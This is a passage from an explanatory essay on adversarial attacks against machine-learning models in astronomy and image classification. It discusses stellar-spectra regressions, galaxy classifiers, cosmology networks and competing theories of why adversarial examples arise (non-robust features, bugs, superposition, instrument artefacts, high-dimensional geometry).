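| Model | Typical error on new spectra | Shift under attack | Shift from an equal step in pixel 1 |
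|---|---|---|---|
| Correct formula | 0.010 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Stray weights of 0.01 | 0.0105 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Stray weights of 0.1 | 0.033 | 1.0 | 0.32 |

The lenient verdict on the first model makes sense if the aim is to find out whether the model has learned the right dependence. It mostly has, along with some extraneous dependence. The error bar is a better yardstick for deciding whether to trust a particular measurement. An astronomer who published the model's answer for the attacked spectrum with an error bar of 0.0105 would be wrong by more than nine error bars, yet the step that Hogg's third criterion uses for comparison is 32 times the noise in pixel 1 and would be obvious.

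The effect grows with the number of pixels even if the total length of the change stays fixed. A change of length $L$, spread evenly over $n$ pixels, moves each by $L/\sqrt{n}$. If these pixels have stray weights of size $m$, the output shifts by $mL\sqrt{n}$. A change of the same length to pixel 1 alone shifts it by $L$, so the spread-out change is $m\sqrt{n}$ times as effective. With stray weights of 0.01, the two are equally effective at 10,000 irrelevant pixels, and the spread-out change is ten times as effective at a million, though the individual weights are no larger. This assumes that the weights do not shrink as pixels are added, which depends on the fitting method, and theorists have looked for more general results on high-dimensional vulnerability.

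Testing on held-out spectra would not reveal the problem, because they never contain the attacker's pattern. Along the direction of the attack, random noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, while the attack has a size of 0.32. Noise would have to fluctuate by 32 standard deviations to match the attack, and no test set is large enough to include such a fluctuation.

The test score also looks reassuring, since even the model with stray weights of 0.1 accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the labels. The held-out data do contain a hint, because someone who knew that the best achievable error was 0.010 would be suspicious of an error of 0.033. For a linear model with equal, independent noise in every pixel, a threefold success on Hogg's third criterion always comes with an error about three times the minimum. But a scientist who fits a regression because she lacks the correct formula will seldom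 know the minimum.

### Attacks on real stellar spectra

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Linear and Deep-Learning Regressions in Astronomy*, Huang, Martin and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to attack three models on 1,000 randomly chosen spectra from APOGEE, a survey of stars in the Milky Way. Two of the models are discriminative, meaning that they take a spectrum and compute the labels from it. One is a linear regression, and the other is AstroNN, a Bayesian neural network that gives an uncertainty along with its estimate. The third model, The Cannon, is generative. It learns each pixel's value as a quadratic function of the labels, then searches for the labels whose predicted spectrum best matches the observed one.

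To compare the models, Huang and colleagues defined a sensitivity quotient:

$$SQ(f) = \frac{\text{RMSE of the optimal attack}}{\text{RMSE of a random attack}}$$

RMSE is the root-mean-square error, a typical size for the change in the output. A quotient of 1 means that a computed change to the input affects the output no more than a random change of the same size. At an attack strength of 0.01, the quotient was 6.92 for the linear model, 4.50 for The Cannon and 6.93 for AstroNN. The quotients for AstroNN and the linear model are nearly equal, so the network was no more vulnerable than the simplest model on the list.

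The lower figure for The Cannon is consistent with the idea that generative models are more robust, and the one-pixel example suggests why. A generative fit estimates separately how each irrelevant pixel varies with the label. With 1,100 training stars, that estimate would be zero to within about 0.0003, so the attack would shift the inferred label by about 0.003. A least-squares fit that predicts the label from the pixels, using the same stars, gives a shift of 1.0. Real spectra contain absorption lines at many wavelengths, so the difference between the two fits should be much smaller there.

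However, the quotient doesn't address Hogg's criteria, because it compares an attack with random noise, whereas he compared it with a step along the expected gradient. For a linear model, the quotient depends mainly on how evenly the weights are spread over the pixels. If a label depended equally on all 1,000 pixels, the correct formula would have a quotient of about 32, slightly higher than the quotient for the one-pixel example with stray weights of 0.1. A high quotient is therefore a fault only if the target doesn't have the same sensitivity.

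Huang and her colleagues wrote that their attacks were "not incredibly successful", and definitely less successful than the known attacks on image classifiers. They had tried only the simplest method and left attacks on single pixels for later. Hogg had been confident that single-pixel attacks would work, because he expected standard regressions to be very sensitive to particular pixels. His conjecture goes further than anything in the worked example, where no irrelevant pixel has enough weight to matter by itself.

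The project then ran into difficulty because an attacker needs accurate derivatives of the output with respect to the input. Hogg explained in *adversarial attacks and model derivatives* (2021) that these are often hard to get. Some methods use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each prediction, and others combine the answers of several networks. Software can differentiate such a model, but the result isn't always the derivative the attacker needs. Hogg, Huang and Villar concluded that they might have to reimplement all the methods themselves, perhaps in "straw-person forms". An attack on a simplified copy is weaker evidence against the original, because the original's defenders can say that the fault lies in the copy.

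Huang also compared the gradients of the predicted stellar parameters with respect to the spectra. These differed greatly between machine-learning methods, and also from what physical models of stellar atmospheres imply. This comparison comes closer to testing premise 2 than the sensitivity quotient does, because it checks the model's response against an independent expectation and doesn't require a successful attack.

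Villar presented attacks on stellar spectroscopy at a meeting on machine learning in astronomy in December 2019. According to Hogg's account in *#MLringberg2019, day 2* (2019), the audience interrupted her talk and disagreed about what the attacks mean for a method and whether they are revealing or important.

### Changing one pixel of a galaxy

Hogg passed over models that sort galaxy images into spirals and ellipticals. He doubted that this was a very good use of machine learning in astronomy, but it is a common one, existing attacks on classifiers apply to it directly, and others have tried them. In *DeepAdversaries*, Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues (2021) trained networks to sort simulated galaxies into spirals, ellipticals and mergers, then let an attacker change a single pixel of a 100-by-100 image.

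The attack starts with a population of candidate pixels, generates variations on them, and keeps those that raise the network's score for a chosen wrong class. It doesn't use gradients, and the search stopped after at most 80 rounds. Under attack, a standard network called ResNet18 put 136 of 150 test images in the wrong class, and a smaller network put 134 in the wrong class.

Cosmic rays, dead camera pixels and image compression can all corrupt single pixels in astronomical images, and Ćiprijanović and colleagues used the attack as a stand-in for such errors. It is a pessimistic stand-in because the attacker searches for the most damaging pixel and value, while a cosmic ray hits a pixel at random. The 136 flipped images therefore show that harmful accidents are possible for nearly every galaxy, but not how often they would happen.

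The right answer is also easier to determine here than for most images, because the labels come from a formula applied to two statistics. One describes how unevenly the light is distributed among the pixels, and the other how far the brightest parts lie from the centre. Anyone could recompute them for an altered image to check whether the galaxy had changed class. Altering one pixel in 10,000 should seldom change the class, except for galaxies that were already close to a boundary.

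Ćiprijanović and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem with domain adaptation, which encourages the network to use features that two sets of images have in common. They applied it to a low-noise set, equivalent to ten years of observing, and a high-noise set, equivalent to one year. Accuracy rose from 72% to 82% on the low-noise images and from 43% to 66% on the high-noise ones. The attacker had to search longer and push the image about 2.3 times as far in the network's internal coordinates, but the attack still flipped the same 136 images. Ordinary noise was a serious problem even without an attacker, since the original network misclassified more than half of the high-noise images.

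Distance measurements have the same weakness. Astronomers often estimate a galaxy's redshift, which indicates its distance, from images taken through a few coloured filters. *Adversarial training applied to Convolutional Neural Network for photometric redshift predictions* (2020) reports that a network trained to do this failed dramatically after image changes so small that one would expect little effect. Images altered to fool one network could also mislead another with a different design. Retraining on altered images helped, but did not fully solve the problem.

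### A systematic error designed to do harm

All of these attacks look contrived, and an astronomer can reasonably ask whether nature or an instrument would ever produce anything similar. *Plausible Adversarial Attacks on Direct Parameter Inference Models in Astrophysics* (Horowitz and Melchior, 2022) addressed this question for networks that estimate two cosmological parameters from a map of the matter in the universe. The parameters are $\Omega_M$, the fraction of the universe's energy that is matter, and $\sigma_8$, a measure of how clumpy the matter is.

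The standard method first reduces the map to its power spectrum, which gives the strength of the clumping at each length scale, averaged over the whole map. This discards information, because gravity gathers matter into filaments and clusters that the average doesn't fully describe. Networks can use small-scale features of the map to recover some of this information, which is why cosmologists want them. Horowitz and Melchior expected the reliance on these features to cause problems.

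They ran 10,000 simulations with different values of the two parameters. Each simulation followed about 260,000 particles in a cube some 600 million light-years across, which is small and very coarse by the standards of cosmology. They projected the matter in each cube onto a flat map and used the maps from 70% of the simulations to train a convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns. For each parameter, the network outputs a best estimate and an uncertainty $\sigma$.

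Horowitz and Melchior's first attack repeated the fast gradient sign method for ten small steps. The second imitated a systematic error, which affects the data in a consistent way. They restricted themselves to a simple rule, the same for every pixel, in which the error depends on the density there and switches smoothly on or off around a threshold. They suggested that a badly calibrated detector or some unforeseen behaviour of gas in galaxy clusters might cause such an error. They adjusted the rule by hand until it did damage, and scaled it to change the map by about as much in total as the first attack.

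Both attacks moved the inferred parameters by about $2\sigma$ while changing the power spectrum by less than 0.1%. The average effect over the test maps seems to have been a little smaller. Horowitz and Melchior report a mean Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) of 1.05 for the first attack and 0.98 for the systematic error. If the network's uncertainties stayed the same, either figure corresponds to a combined shift of about $1.4\sigma$.

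Chance alone produces a $2\sigma$ result about 5% of the time, so such a result does not count as a discovery. But systematic error, unlike random error, does not average out with more data. If a larger survey halved the uncertainty and left the systematic error in place, the same shift would become $4\sigma$, and cosmologists might start to believe in new physics.

The main strength of this experiment is that its attack follows a simple rule. An attack that sets every pixel separately needs thousands of coordinated values, whereas a calibration error could follow a rule with three adjustable constants. Still, somebody chose those constants for their effect, so the result shows that an error of a plausible form can be harmful, but not how likely such an error is. Horowitz and Melchior also tested only one network design in one setting, and said that other designs might be more or less vulnerable.

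They mention another limitation: they looked for changes that fool the network and leave the power spectrum alone, but never for the reverse.

The comparison between the two methods is therefore lopsided. An attacker who targeted the power spectrum would also find changes that mislead it, and some of those might leave the network's answer unchanged. Horowitz and Melchior reply that astrophysicists have already studied the sensitivity of power-spectrum methods thoroughly. That is a fair point about what users know, but it doesn't make those methods less sensitive.

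The experiment also departs from Hogg's second criterion, which required a change orthogonal to the expected gradient. Horowitz and Melchior instead checked that the power spectrum hardly changed. But the network is useful only because it responds to things that the power spectrum misses, so a change that the power spectrum misses may still be relevant. Horowitz and Melchior set the simulated universe's $\Omega_M$ and $\sigma_8$ themselves, so they know that the attack left the true values unchanged. The network's answer is certainly further from the truth after the attack, but it is less certain that a perfect analysis of the altered map would have done better.

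### Attacks within the error bars

More recent work defines a small change by the accuracy of the instrument. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, developed an attack for IceCube, a neutrino telescope made of 5,160 light sensors buried in the ice at the South Pole. In 2024 the IceCube team reported seven candidate tau neutrinos, where they expected about 0.5 false ones, and they had used neural networks to pick them out. The attack looks for an altered input $x'$ that minimises

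$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{x_i - x'_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2 + \beta\,\big(f(x') - g\big)^2$$

The first term penalizes changes to the $N$ pixels, measuring each change relative to that pixel's uncertainty $\sigma_i$. The second is the distance between the network's score and the attacker's target $g$, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. If only implausibly large changes would lower the score, minimizing the total leaves the classification unchanged.

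With uncertainties of 10%, roughly those of the experiment, the attack changed the classification of one of the seven candidates. Changing the other six required uncertainties of about 100%, which the experimenters can rule out. In simulations, events that the network had misclassified were as easy to change as the one that changed, and correctly classified tau neutrinos were as hard to change as the other six. One doubtful event in seven is also consistent with the expected background of 0.5 events. The attack thus helps to separate the network's unreliable answers from its reliable ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a successful attack discredits them all. Flek and colleagues left regressions to future work.

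Particle physicists have since tightened the constraints. In *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026) required an attack's changes to the data to stay within measurement uncertainties, favour no direction, and leave the distribution of each measured quantity almost unchanged. In one test, a small network separated two kinds of simulated particle collision using 12 measured quantities. A second network, trained to tell altered collisions from originals, did no better than guessing. At a fixed rate of rejecting unwanted collisions, the attack reduced the share of wanted collisions the first network identified from 60% to 58%. A simple set of thresholds was unaffected, but it identified only 39%. As in the cosmology experiment, the attack targeted only the network.

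Teams that analyse real cosmological surveys judge an error by how far it shifts the result relative to the final error bar. For the Dark Energy Survey, which maps the distribution of matter from images of distant galaxies, *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 results* (2025) describes a deep-learning analysis that the team tested on simulated data with deliberate flaws. The team required the inferred parameters to shift by less than $0.3\sigma$, and the analysis met that limit. A related analysis, *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 results* (2026), passed the same test for the effects of galaxy formation, which can make matter look less clumpy than it is. This limit is much stricter than the $2\sigma$ shifts of 2022, but the teams chose the flaws from a list of known concerns and did not search for the worst ones. Horowitz and Melchior had asked for robustness to all conceivable errors, including those that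 nobody had studied for the older methods.

Any standard stated in multiples of $\sigma$ also depends on the model estimating $\sigma$ correctly. *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite* (2026) reports tests of networks that infer $\Omega_M$ and $\sigma_8$ from simulated galaxies. The test simulations treated galaxy formation differently from the training simulations. No attacker designed the difference, and the correct answers were known in advance. The networks failed, and their stated uncertainties stayed too small. For $\sigma_8$ this happened even when the number of galaxies was within the training range, so an astronomer applying such a network to the real sky would see an answer with a small stated uncertainty and no sign of error.

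## Whether the model's surprising answer is a mistake

An astronomer who calls a 300-degree jump in a temperature estimate an error has to assume that the pattern added to the spectrum carries no information about temperature. A defender of the model can question that assumption. Learned models sometimes predict better than people do, so they presumably use information that people miss, and an attack may work by changing that information. If so, the model would be responding to real evidence, and premise 2 would need more support than an expert's impression that nothing relevant has changed. The best evidence for this defence comes from an experiment on photographs.

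### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in a picture is. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of $y f(x)$ is above zero. A useful feature is non-robust if the average of $y f(x+\delta)$ falls below zero when an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change $\delta$ to every input. Such a feature predicts the label in ordinary data, but a small perturbation can reverse what it indicates. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, so it rewards using a faint texture that predicts "cat" as much as using whiskers.

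To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and his group built training sets in which almost nothing else could teach a network to classify ordinary photographs correctly:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. They took each training photograph, say of a cat, and picked a target class, say "frog".
3. They altered the photograph slightly until the network classified it as a frog. A person would still see a cat.
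4. They labelled the altered photograph "frog".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered photographs with their new labels.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

In one version they chose the target class at random, so the visible shapes in the new training set had almost nothing to do with the labels. In the other, the old class determined the new one, so that every cat was relabeled as a frog, for example. Visible shape then predicted the new labels during training, but a network that relied on it would learn to call cats frogs and get nearly every test photograph wrong. They also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

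| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new label random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. When the target class was random, the attacker's pattern was almost the only thing that connected an altered photograph with its new label. The new network must have learned from those patterns, and what it learned also worked on unaltered photographs. When the original class determined the new one, visible shape also predicted the new label, but relying on shape would have given wrong answers in the test, so the network's success must again have come from the patterns. Similar patterns must therefore occur in ordinary photographs and correlate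 with the correct classes. This makes them unlike the stray weights in the spectrum with one informative pixel, which could predict nothing about new stars.

The result also helps explain why an attack computed for one network often fools another, since networks that pick up the same faint patterns share the same weakness. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered photographs, and the original attacks more often fooled the designs that learned more from those photographs.

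The experiment does not show that every attack works this way, and a footnote in the paper allows for other causes. The accuracies also don't measure how much an ordinary network relies on faint patterns when it can use visible features such as whiskers. The test and training photographs both came from CIFAR-10, so the experiment shows only that the patterns are regularities of that collection. A scientist can't tell from it whether a pattern reflects a fact about frogs, how people photograph frogs, or how software shrinks the pictures.

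### Good evidence and a wrong answer

Even where the pattern is good evidence, the answer to the attacked input can be wrong. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a simple mathematical case in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of data. They traced the vulnerability to a mismatch between two ways of measuring a change to the input. The attacker is limited by the change's absolute size, but the classifier's answer depends on its size relative to the natural variation in the data.

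Suppose an instrument records two numbers for every star, and each star is equally likely to be a giant or a dwarf. The first number averages $+1$ for giants and $-1$ for dwarfs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only $+0.01$ for giants and $-0.01$ for dwarfs, but its standard deviation is 0.005. Despite the smaller difference in averages, a rule using only the second number classifies 97.7% of stars correctly, compared with 84% for a rule using only the first. The best rule uses both and classifies 98.7% correctly. If an attacker shifts every star's second number by 0.02 toward the other type's average, the accuracy of that rule falls to 9%.

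More data would not improve the rule, since it is already the best possible rule for these stars. Suppose a giant has typical readings of $+1$ and $+0.01$, and the attacker changes the second to $-0.01$. For anyone who doesn't suspect tampering, the odds are now about 400 to 1 that the star is a dwarf. "Dwarf" is the reasonable answer, but it is false because the attacker changed only the record of the star. Similarly, if someone pumps air out of a room, a barometer inside will fall, and a forecaster who trusts it will predict a storm that isn't coming, even though a falling barometer is evidence of storms.

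Despite this defence, the network's answer was wrong. The animal in front of the camera was a panda, and altering the image file didn't change that, so premise 2 still holds. But the failure now looks different, because the network may have been responding to a feature that ordinarily carries information, and it matters a great deal to scientists what that feature is.

### Attacks that carry no information

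Other attacks exploit only a quirk of one network. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) trained ten extra networks of the same design as the one he wanted to attack, then searched for changes that would fool the first network but that the other ten still classified correctly. His attacks fooled the first network 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of them also fooled a freshly trained network, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack.

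He then repeated the relabelling experiment with these attacks, shifting every class to the next one on the list. The new network scored 2.5% on ordinary photographs, well below chance, but 75.9% when he graded it against the shifted labels. It had therefore learned to match the visible shapes to the shifted labels, and had learned nothing from the attack patterns. With standard attacks, the same procedure gave 23.7% on the true labels.

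Nakkiran also built a problem with no faint patterns. Each image is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule solves it and resists attacks of up to 0.9 on a scale where black is $-1$ and white is $+1$. But when he trained a large network until it matched 99.9% of its 10,000 training labels, including wrong ones, a change of 0.01 could flip its classification of almost any test image. Memorising the wrong labels had made the network vulnerable. After a single pass through the data, before it had memorised them, it was robust.

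Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do, and that removing the bugs would therefore not remove the problem. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds and calls Nakkiran's kind "adversarial bugs". Anyone who invokes hidden information therefore needs evidence that the example comes from a useful feature. The claim that a stellar regression detected something real has very little support if an attack on it fails against a second, independently trained regression and a new model trained on the attacked spectra learns nothing useful about real ones.

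Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned even the useful patterns. They reasoned that a feature that captures something important about pictures should help a network however it is trained. They made one set of images with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones, then trained networks on each set in four ways. One used labels. The other three trained the network without labels to match altered copies of the same picture, fill in missing patches, or remove added noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal activity to measure how well it separated the classes, and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with the original photographs.

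On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 79.1% of the original accuracy under every training method. The non-robust features did well when the training used labels, but kept just 30.7% under the worst method. Attacks also carried over poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when they had the same design. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of learning, rather like a meaningless mark planted on all the training pictures of one class.

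Their standard of usefulness is demanding. A network can learn to fill in missing patches without preserving a faint pattern that only helps tell frogs from cats, so the pattern could predict the label well and still fail their test. The result therefore doesn't overturn the relabelling experiment, but it does weaken the hope that the patterns reveal something deep about frogs, because one would expect networks to learn something deep through more than one kind of training.

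### Features that share space

A newer explanation attributes the vulnerability to superposition, in which a network layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, found that small networks became more vulnerable as they stored more features per dimension, but its conclusions about how much this explains in practice were tentative.

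Suppose a layer has only two numbers in which to store three features, and spreads their directions evenly, 120 degrees apart. The network reads off the strength of a feature by projecting onto its direction. Since the cosine of 120 degrees is $-0.5$, the reading for feature 1 is

$$a_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(a_2 + a_3)$$

where $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are the true strengths. If inputs rarely contain more than one of the features, the overlap seldom does harm. An attacker can exploit it, though, by raising features 2 and 3, which lowers the reading for feature 1 without touching feature 1 itself. Real networks have many more features with smaller overlaps. If 400 features each overlap a direction by 0.05, and the attacker raises each by 0.05, the reading shifts by 1. This is the arithmetic of attacks on linear models again, with stored features in place of pixels.

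Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on an artificial task. Each input lists amounts of evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. Because the rule is explicit, they could recompute the right answer after every attack, and they counted an attack as successful only if that answer had not changed. The surprising answers were therefore definitely mistakes, and showing this did not depend on human perception. The attacks also closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 would be perfect agreement. As the networks' arrangements of features became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%.

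The evidence from ordinary image networks is less direct. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) raised and lowered superposition in toy networks and found that vulnerability rose and fell with it, but nobody knows how to control superposition in a full-sized network. They instead estimated it in ResNet18, a standard image network, by measuring how accurately a second network could reconstruct ResNet18's internal activity from a small number of features. The reconstruction was more accurate for more robust versions of ResNet18, which suggests that these have less superposition. A strong attack also raised the average number of active features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, so it is compatible with the other explanations.

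Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the relabelling experiment. On their account, an attack pattern activates a mix of features that are useful for other purposes and happen to overlap with "frog". A new network trained on such patterns could learn something useful from them even if none of these features is a faint sign of frogs. If they are right, the new network's good accuracy is weaker evidence than it first appears that the original network had detected something about frogs that people can't see.

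### Lens flares and Doppler shifts

In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that the debate over whether non-robust features are signal or noise overlooks the possibility that some are artefacts, which are systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. A lens flare, for example, is not part of the scene, but it appears predictably whenever a bright light strikes the lens at certain angles.

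Artefacts mislead people who don't know where they come from. The pitch of a train's horn drops as the train passes, and a listener who doesn't know why will conclude that the horn has changed its note. Once physicists understood this Doppler shift, they could use it to measure speed, and weather forecasters now use it to tell how fast rain is approaching. Buckner's mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. A sum of smooth waves that approximates a signal with a sudden jump will overshoot at the jump, and adding more waves narrows the overshoot without removing it. The overshoot accurately shows where the jump is but not how high the signal goes, so it could help someone time heartbeats but could do harm if used to calibrate the voltage of a pacemaker.

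Buckner therefore wants researchers to classify non-robust features, rather than discard them or trust them blindly, and to work out which network designs and training choices produce which kinds. One of his tests is triangulation, which sociologists use when none of their instruments is fully reliable. They study the same question with several very different methods and give more credence to an answer that recurs across them. The experiment by Li and colleagues can be read as a triangulation test that the non-robust features of CIFAR-10 mostly failed.

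In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), Buckner goes further and argues that a network's answer on an adversarial example may sometimes be correct. He relies on the relabelling experiment. If the features are predictively valid in natural data, people may fail to use them only because their senses or minds aren't sharp enough, and calling the answer a mistake assumes that human judgement is the standard. His earlier paper gives the example of birds, many of which have four kinds of colour receptor where most people have three. A patch of plumage that looks dull to us can therefore have vivid colours that a potential mate sees.

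This argument is persuasive for natural inputs but much less so for deliberate attacks. If a network and an astronomer disagree about an unusual spectrum, the network may well be right, and the astronomer's surprise doesn't show otherwise. But an attacker normally starts from an input with a known answer and alters only the file, as with the giant that became a "dwarf". The network's new answer would be correct only if the question changed from "What animal is this?" to something like "Which class's patterns does this file contain?" Someone might ask that when studying photographs, but not when studying pandas.

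### Green and grue

The question of which patterns to trust rests on a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman called the new riddle of induction. A thing is "grue" if it is green before some future time $t$ or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which make opposite predictions about emeralds after $t$. Everyone expects emeralds after $t$ to be green rather than grue, but it is surprisingly hard to say why.

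Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions one. Suppose "bleen" means blue before $t$ or green after it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue before $t$ and bleen afterwards, and would say that ours is the word that mentions a date. As Buckner recounts in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), Goodman concluded that "green" has nothing in its favour except its long record of use. W. V. Quine offered some reassurance, arguing that evolution shaped our sense of which things are alike because ancestors who tracked unhelpful similarities tended not to survive.

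Quine's reassurance doesn't cover non-robust features, since human perception ignores them. Buckner points out that this is no reason to reject them, because Quine expected mature sciences to outgrow our inborn sense of similarity and keep whatever worked.

Held-out data, like emeralds examined before $t$, cannot distinguish hypotheses that differ only on unobserved cases. For example, we could take a good measure of furriness and reverse its sign whenever a picture contains a faint pattern that no real photograph has. The original and altered measures agree on every photograph in any test set, but an attacker who adds the pattern makes them disagree completely. Nakkiran uses a construction like this to argue that the formal definition of a non-robust feature is empty, since every dataset has such features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that the definition includes these altered measures. They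 reply that if there were no other non-robust features, networks trained on the relabelled photographs could not have done well on ordinary ones, which seems right.

Their answer still covers only photographs from the same collection. A pattern may hold throughout one dataset and fail in the next, so a scientist needs to know how far beyond the dataset it holds. That usually requires knowing why the pattern is correlated with the label.

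### When the pattern comes from the telescope

Two invented cases show why this matters. In the first, a survey uses two cameras to record the spectra of equal numbers of giant and dwarf stars. Light reflecting inside camera A's detector leaves faint ripples in its spectra. Because of scheduling, the team used camera A for 90% of the giants and only 10% of the dwarfs. Classifying the stars by their absorption lines, which, unlike the ripples, depend on the star, gives the right answer for 80% of them.

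Suppose a network has to combine a yes-or-no reading of the ripples with an independent yes-or-no reading of the lines. When the two conflict, the ripples are right 9 times for every 4 times the lines are, so the most accurate rule on these data is to always follow the ripples. The network scores 90% on held-out spectra this way. An attacker then adds faint ripples to a dwarf's spectrum, and the network classifies the star as a giant.

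The model's defender can truthfully reply that the ripples are real and predict the label on new data. That is a good defence if the astronomers only want to sort the remaining stars from the same survey, observed on the same schedule, since 90% is better than 80%. But if they apply the network to a survey that assigned its cameras at random, its accuracy drops to 50%, the same as tossing a coin. And anyone who studied the network to learn how giants differ from dwarfs would wrongly conclude that giants have ripples. Here the defender concedes Hogg's point, because the regularity the model found, though real, was in the observing schedule.

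In the second case, a network estimates the brightness of very bright stars from images. These stars saturate the detector, so the central pixels record the same maximum value however bright the star is. The struts that hold the telescope's smaller mirror scatter some of the star's light into long spikes around it. The spikes brighten in proportion to the star, so they are among the best evidence of its brightness left in the image. When an attacker lengthens them slightly, the network's estimate rises. An astronomer who regards the spikes as irrelevant will wrongly call this a failure. If she includes the telescope's optics when she calculates the expected gradient, the spikes get a large weight, and the attack no longer meets Hogg's second criterion. The defence therefore works for this model, at least for telescopes with the same struts.

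Both patterns come from the instrument, so we can't choose between the models just by calling the patterns artefacts. The spikes change with the star, but the ripples change with the camera, which was correlated with the type of star only because of how the team scheduled its observations. An astronomer can tell the cases apart by observing one star with both cameras. If the network's answer changes, the network is tracking the camera. This check needs no attacker or gradients, but someone has to think of it, and an attack that works by adding ripples is a strong hint to try it.

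Networks trained on simulations can have the same fault, where the simulation's grid or its recipe for forming galaxies plays the role of camera A. Held-out simulations from the same code can't expose its quirks because they share them, but simulations from a different code sometimes can, as they did for the networks that misjudged the clumpiness of matter. The systematic error that Horowitz and Melchior designed illustrates that a fault in the real detector can also change an answer when nothing about the universe has changed.

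Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a fundamentally human phenomenon, because people choose which changes count as small. That is fair for photographs, where the standard is human eyesight, but for a stellar spectrum the standard is a physical theory of how stars and instruments produce light. The theory may be incomplete, and a model may have found a pattern it leaves out. If so, the pattern should have a physical reason and should still appear when a different telescope observes the same star.

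## Whether a model that has the target right could still be vulnerable

If an attack produces a real mistake, then according to premise 1 the model does not represent its target. A critic can object that small errors are unavoidable and that some problems magnify them, so even a good model will give wrong answers on inputs close to those it gets right. The success of an attack would then depend mostly on the number of pixels, the amount of training data or the difficulty of the problem, and would be very little evidence about whether the model has its target right. Several theorems seem to support this objection.

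### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, studied the objection on an invented problem where the right answer is set by definition. A point belongs to the inner class if its distance from the origin is 1, and to the outer class if it is 1.3. The points were spread evenly over each sphere, and in the main experiments each had 500 coordinates.

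"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network with two hidden layers to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. An attack then moved points only along their own sphere, so that the right answer could not change. It still found errors, on average only 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. When the points had fewer than 100 coordinates, the same attack found no errors.

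The explanation is that nearly all of the inner sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever direction we choose as the pole. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a cap around one pole and right everywhere else. If the cap covers 1% of the surface, its edge is only 0.104 above the equator. The average point is then about 0.104 from an error, and 99% of points are within 0.21 of one.

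No other arrangement of the errors would keep them farther away on average. If the classifier is wrong on a fraction $\mu$ of the sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance $d$ to the nearest error is at most about

$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, such as 2.33 for an error rate of 1%. To double the distance from 0.104, the classifier would have to cut its error rate from 1% to roughly 1 in 600,000. When Gilmer and his colleagues could measure a network's error rate, its errors were about as far away as this limit allows.

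This result partly supports the critic. A classifier can use the correct rule on 99% of the sphere, fail only in one cap, and still have an error close to almost every point. Finding such errors therefore doesn't show that a model gets most of its target wrong.

However, the same paper also contains a good reply to the critic. Its authors trained a simpler network that always separates the classes with an ellipsoid,

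$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

where the $z_i$ are the point's coordinates after a rotation. This network is perfect if and only if every coefficient $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2$, or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, most of the coefficients were outside that range (the paper gives 325 of the 500 in one place and 394 in another). Its estimated error rate was nevertheless at most 1 in 100 billion, because coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out for a random point. An attacker finds the directions in which they don't cancel. With unlimited training data, the network learned 500 correct coefficients and had no adversarial examples at all.

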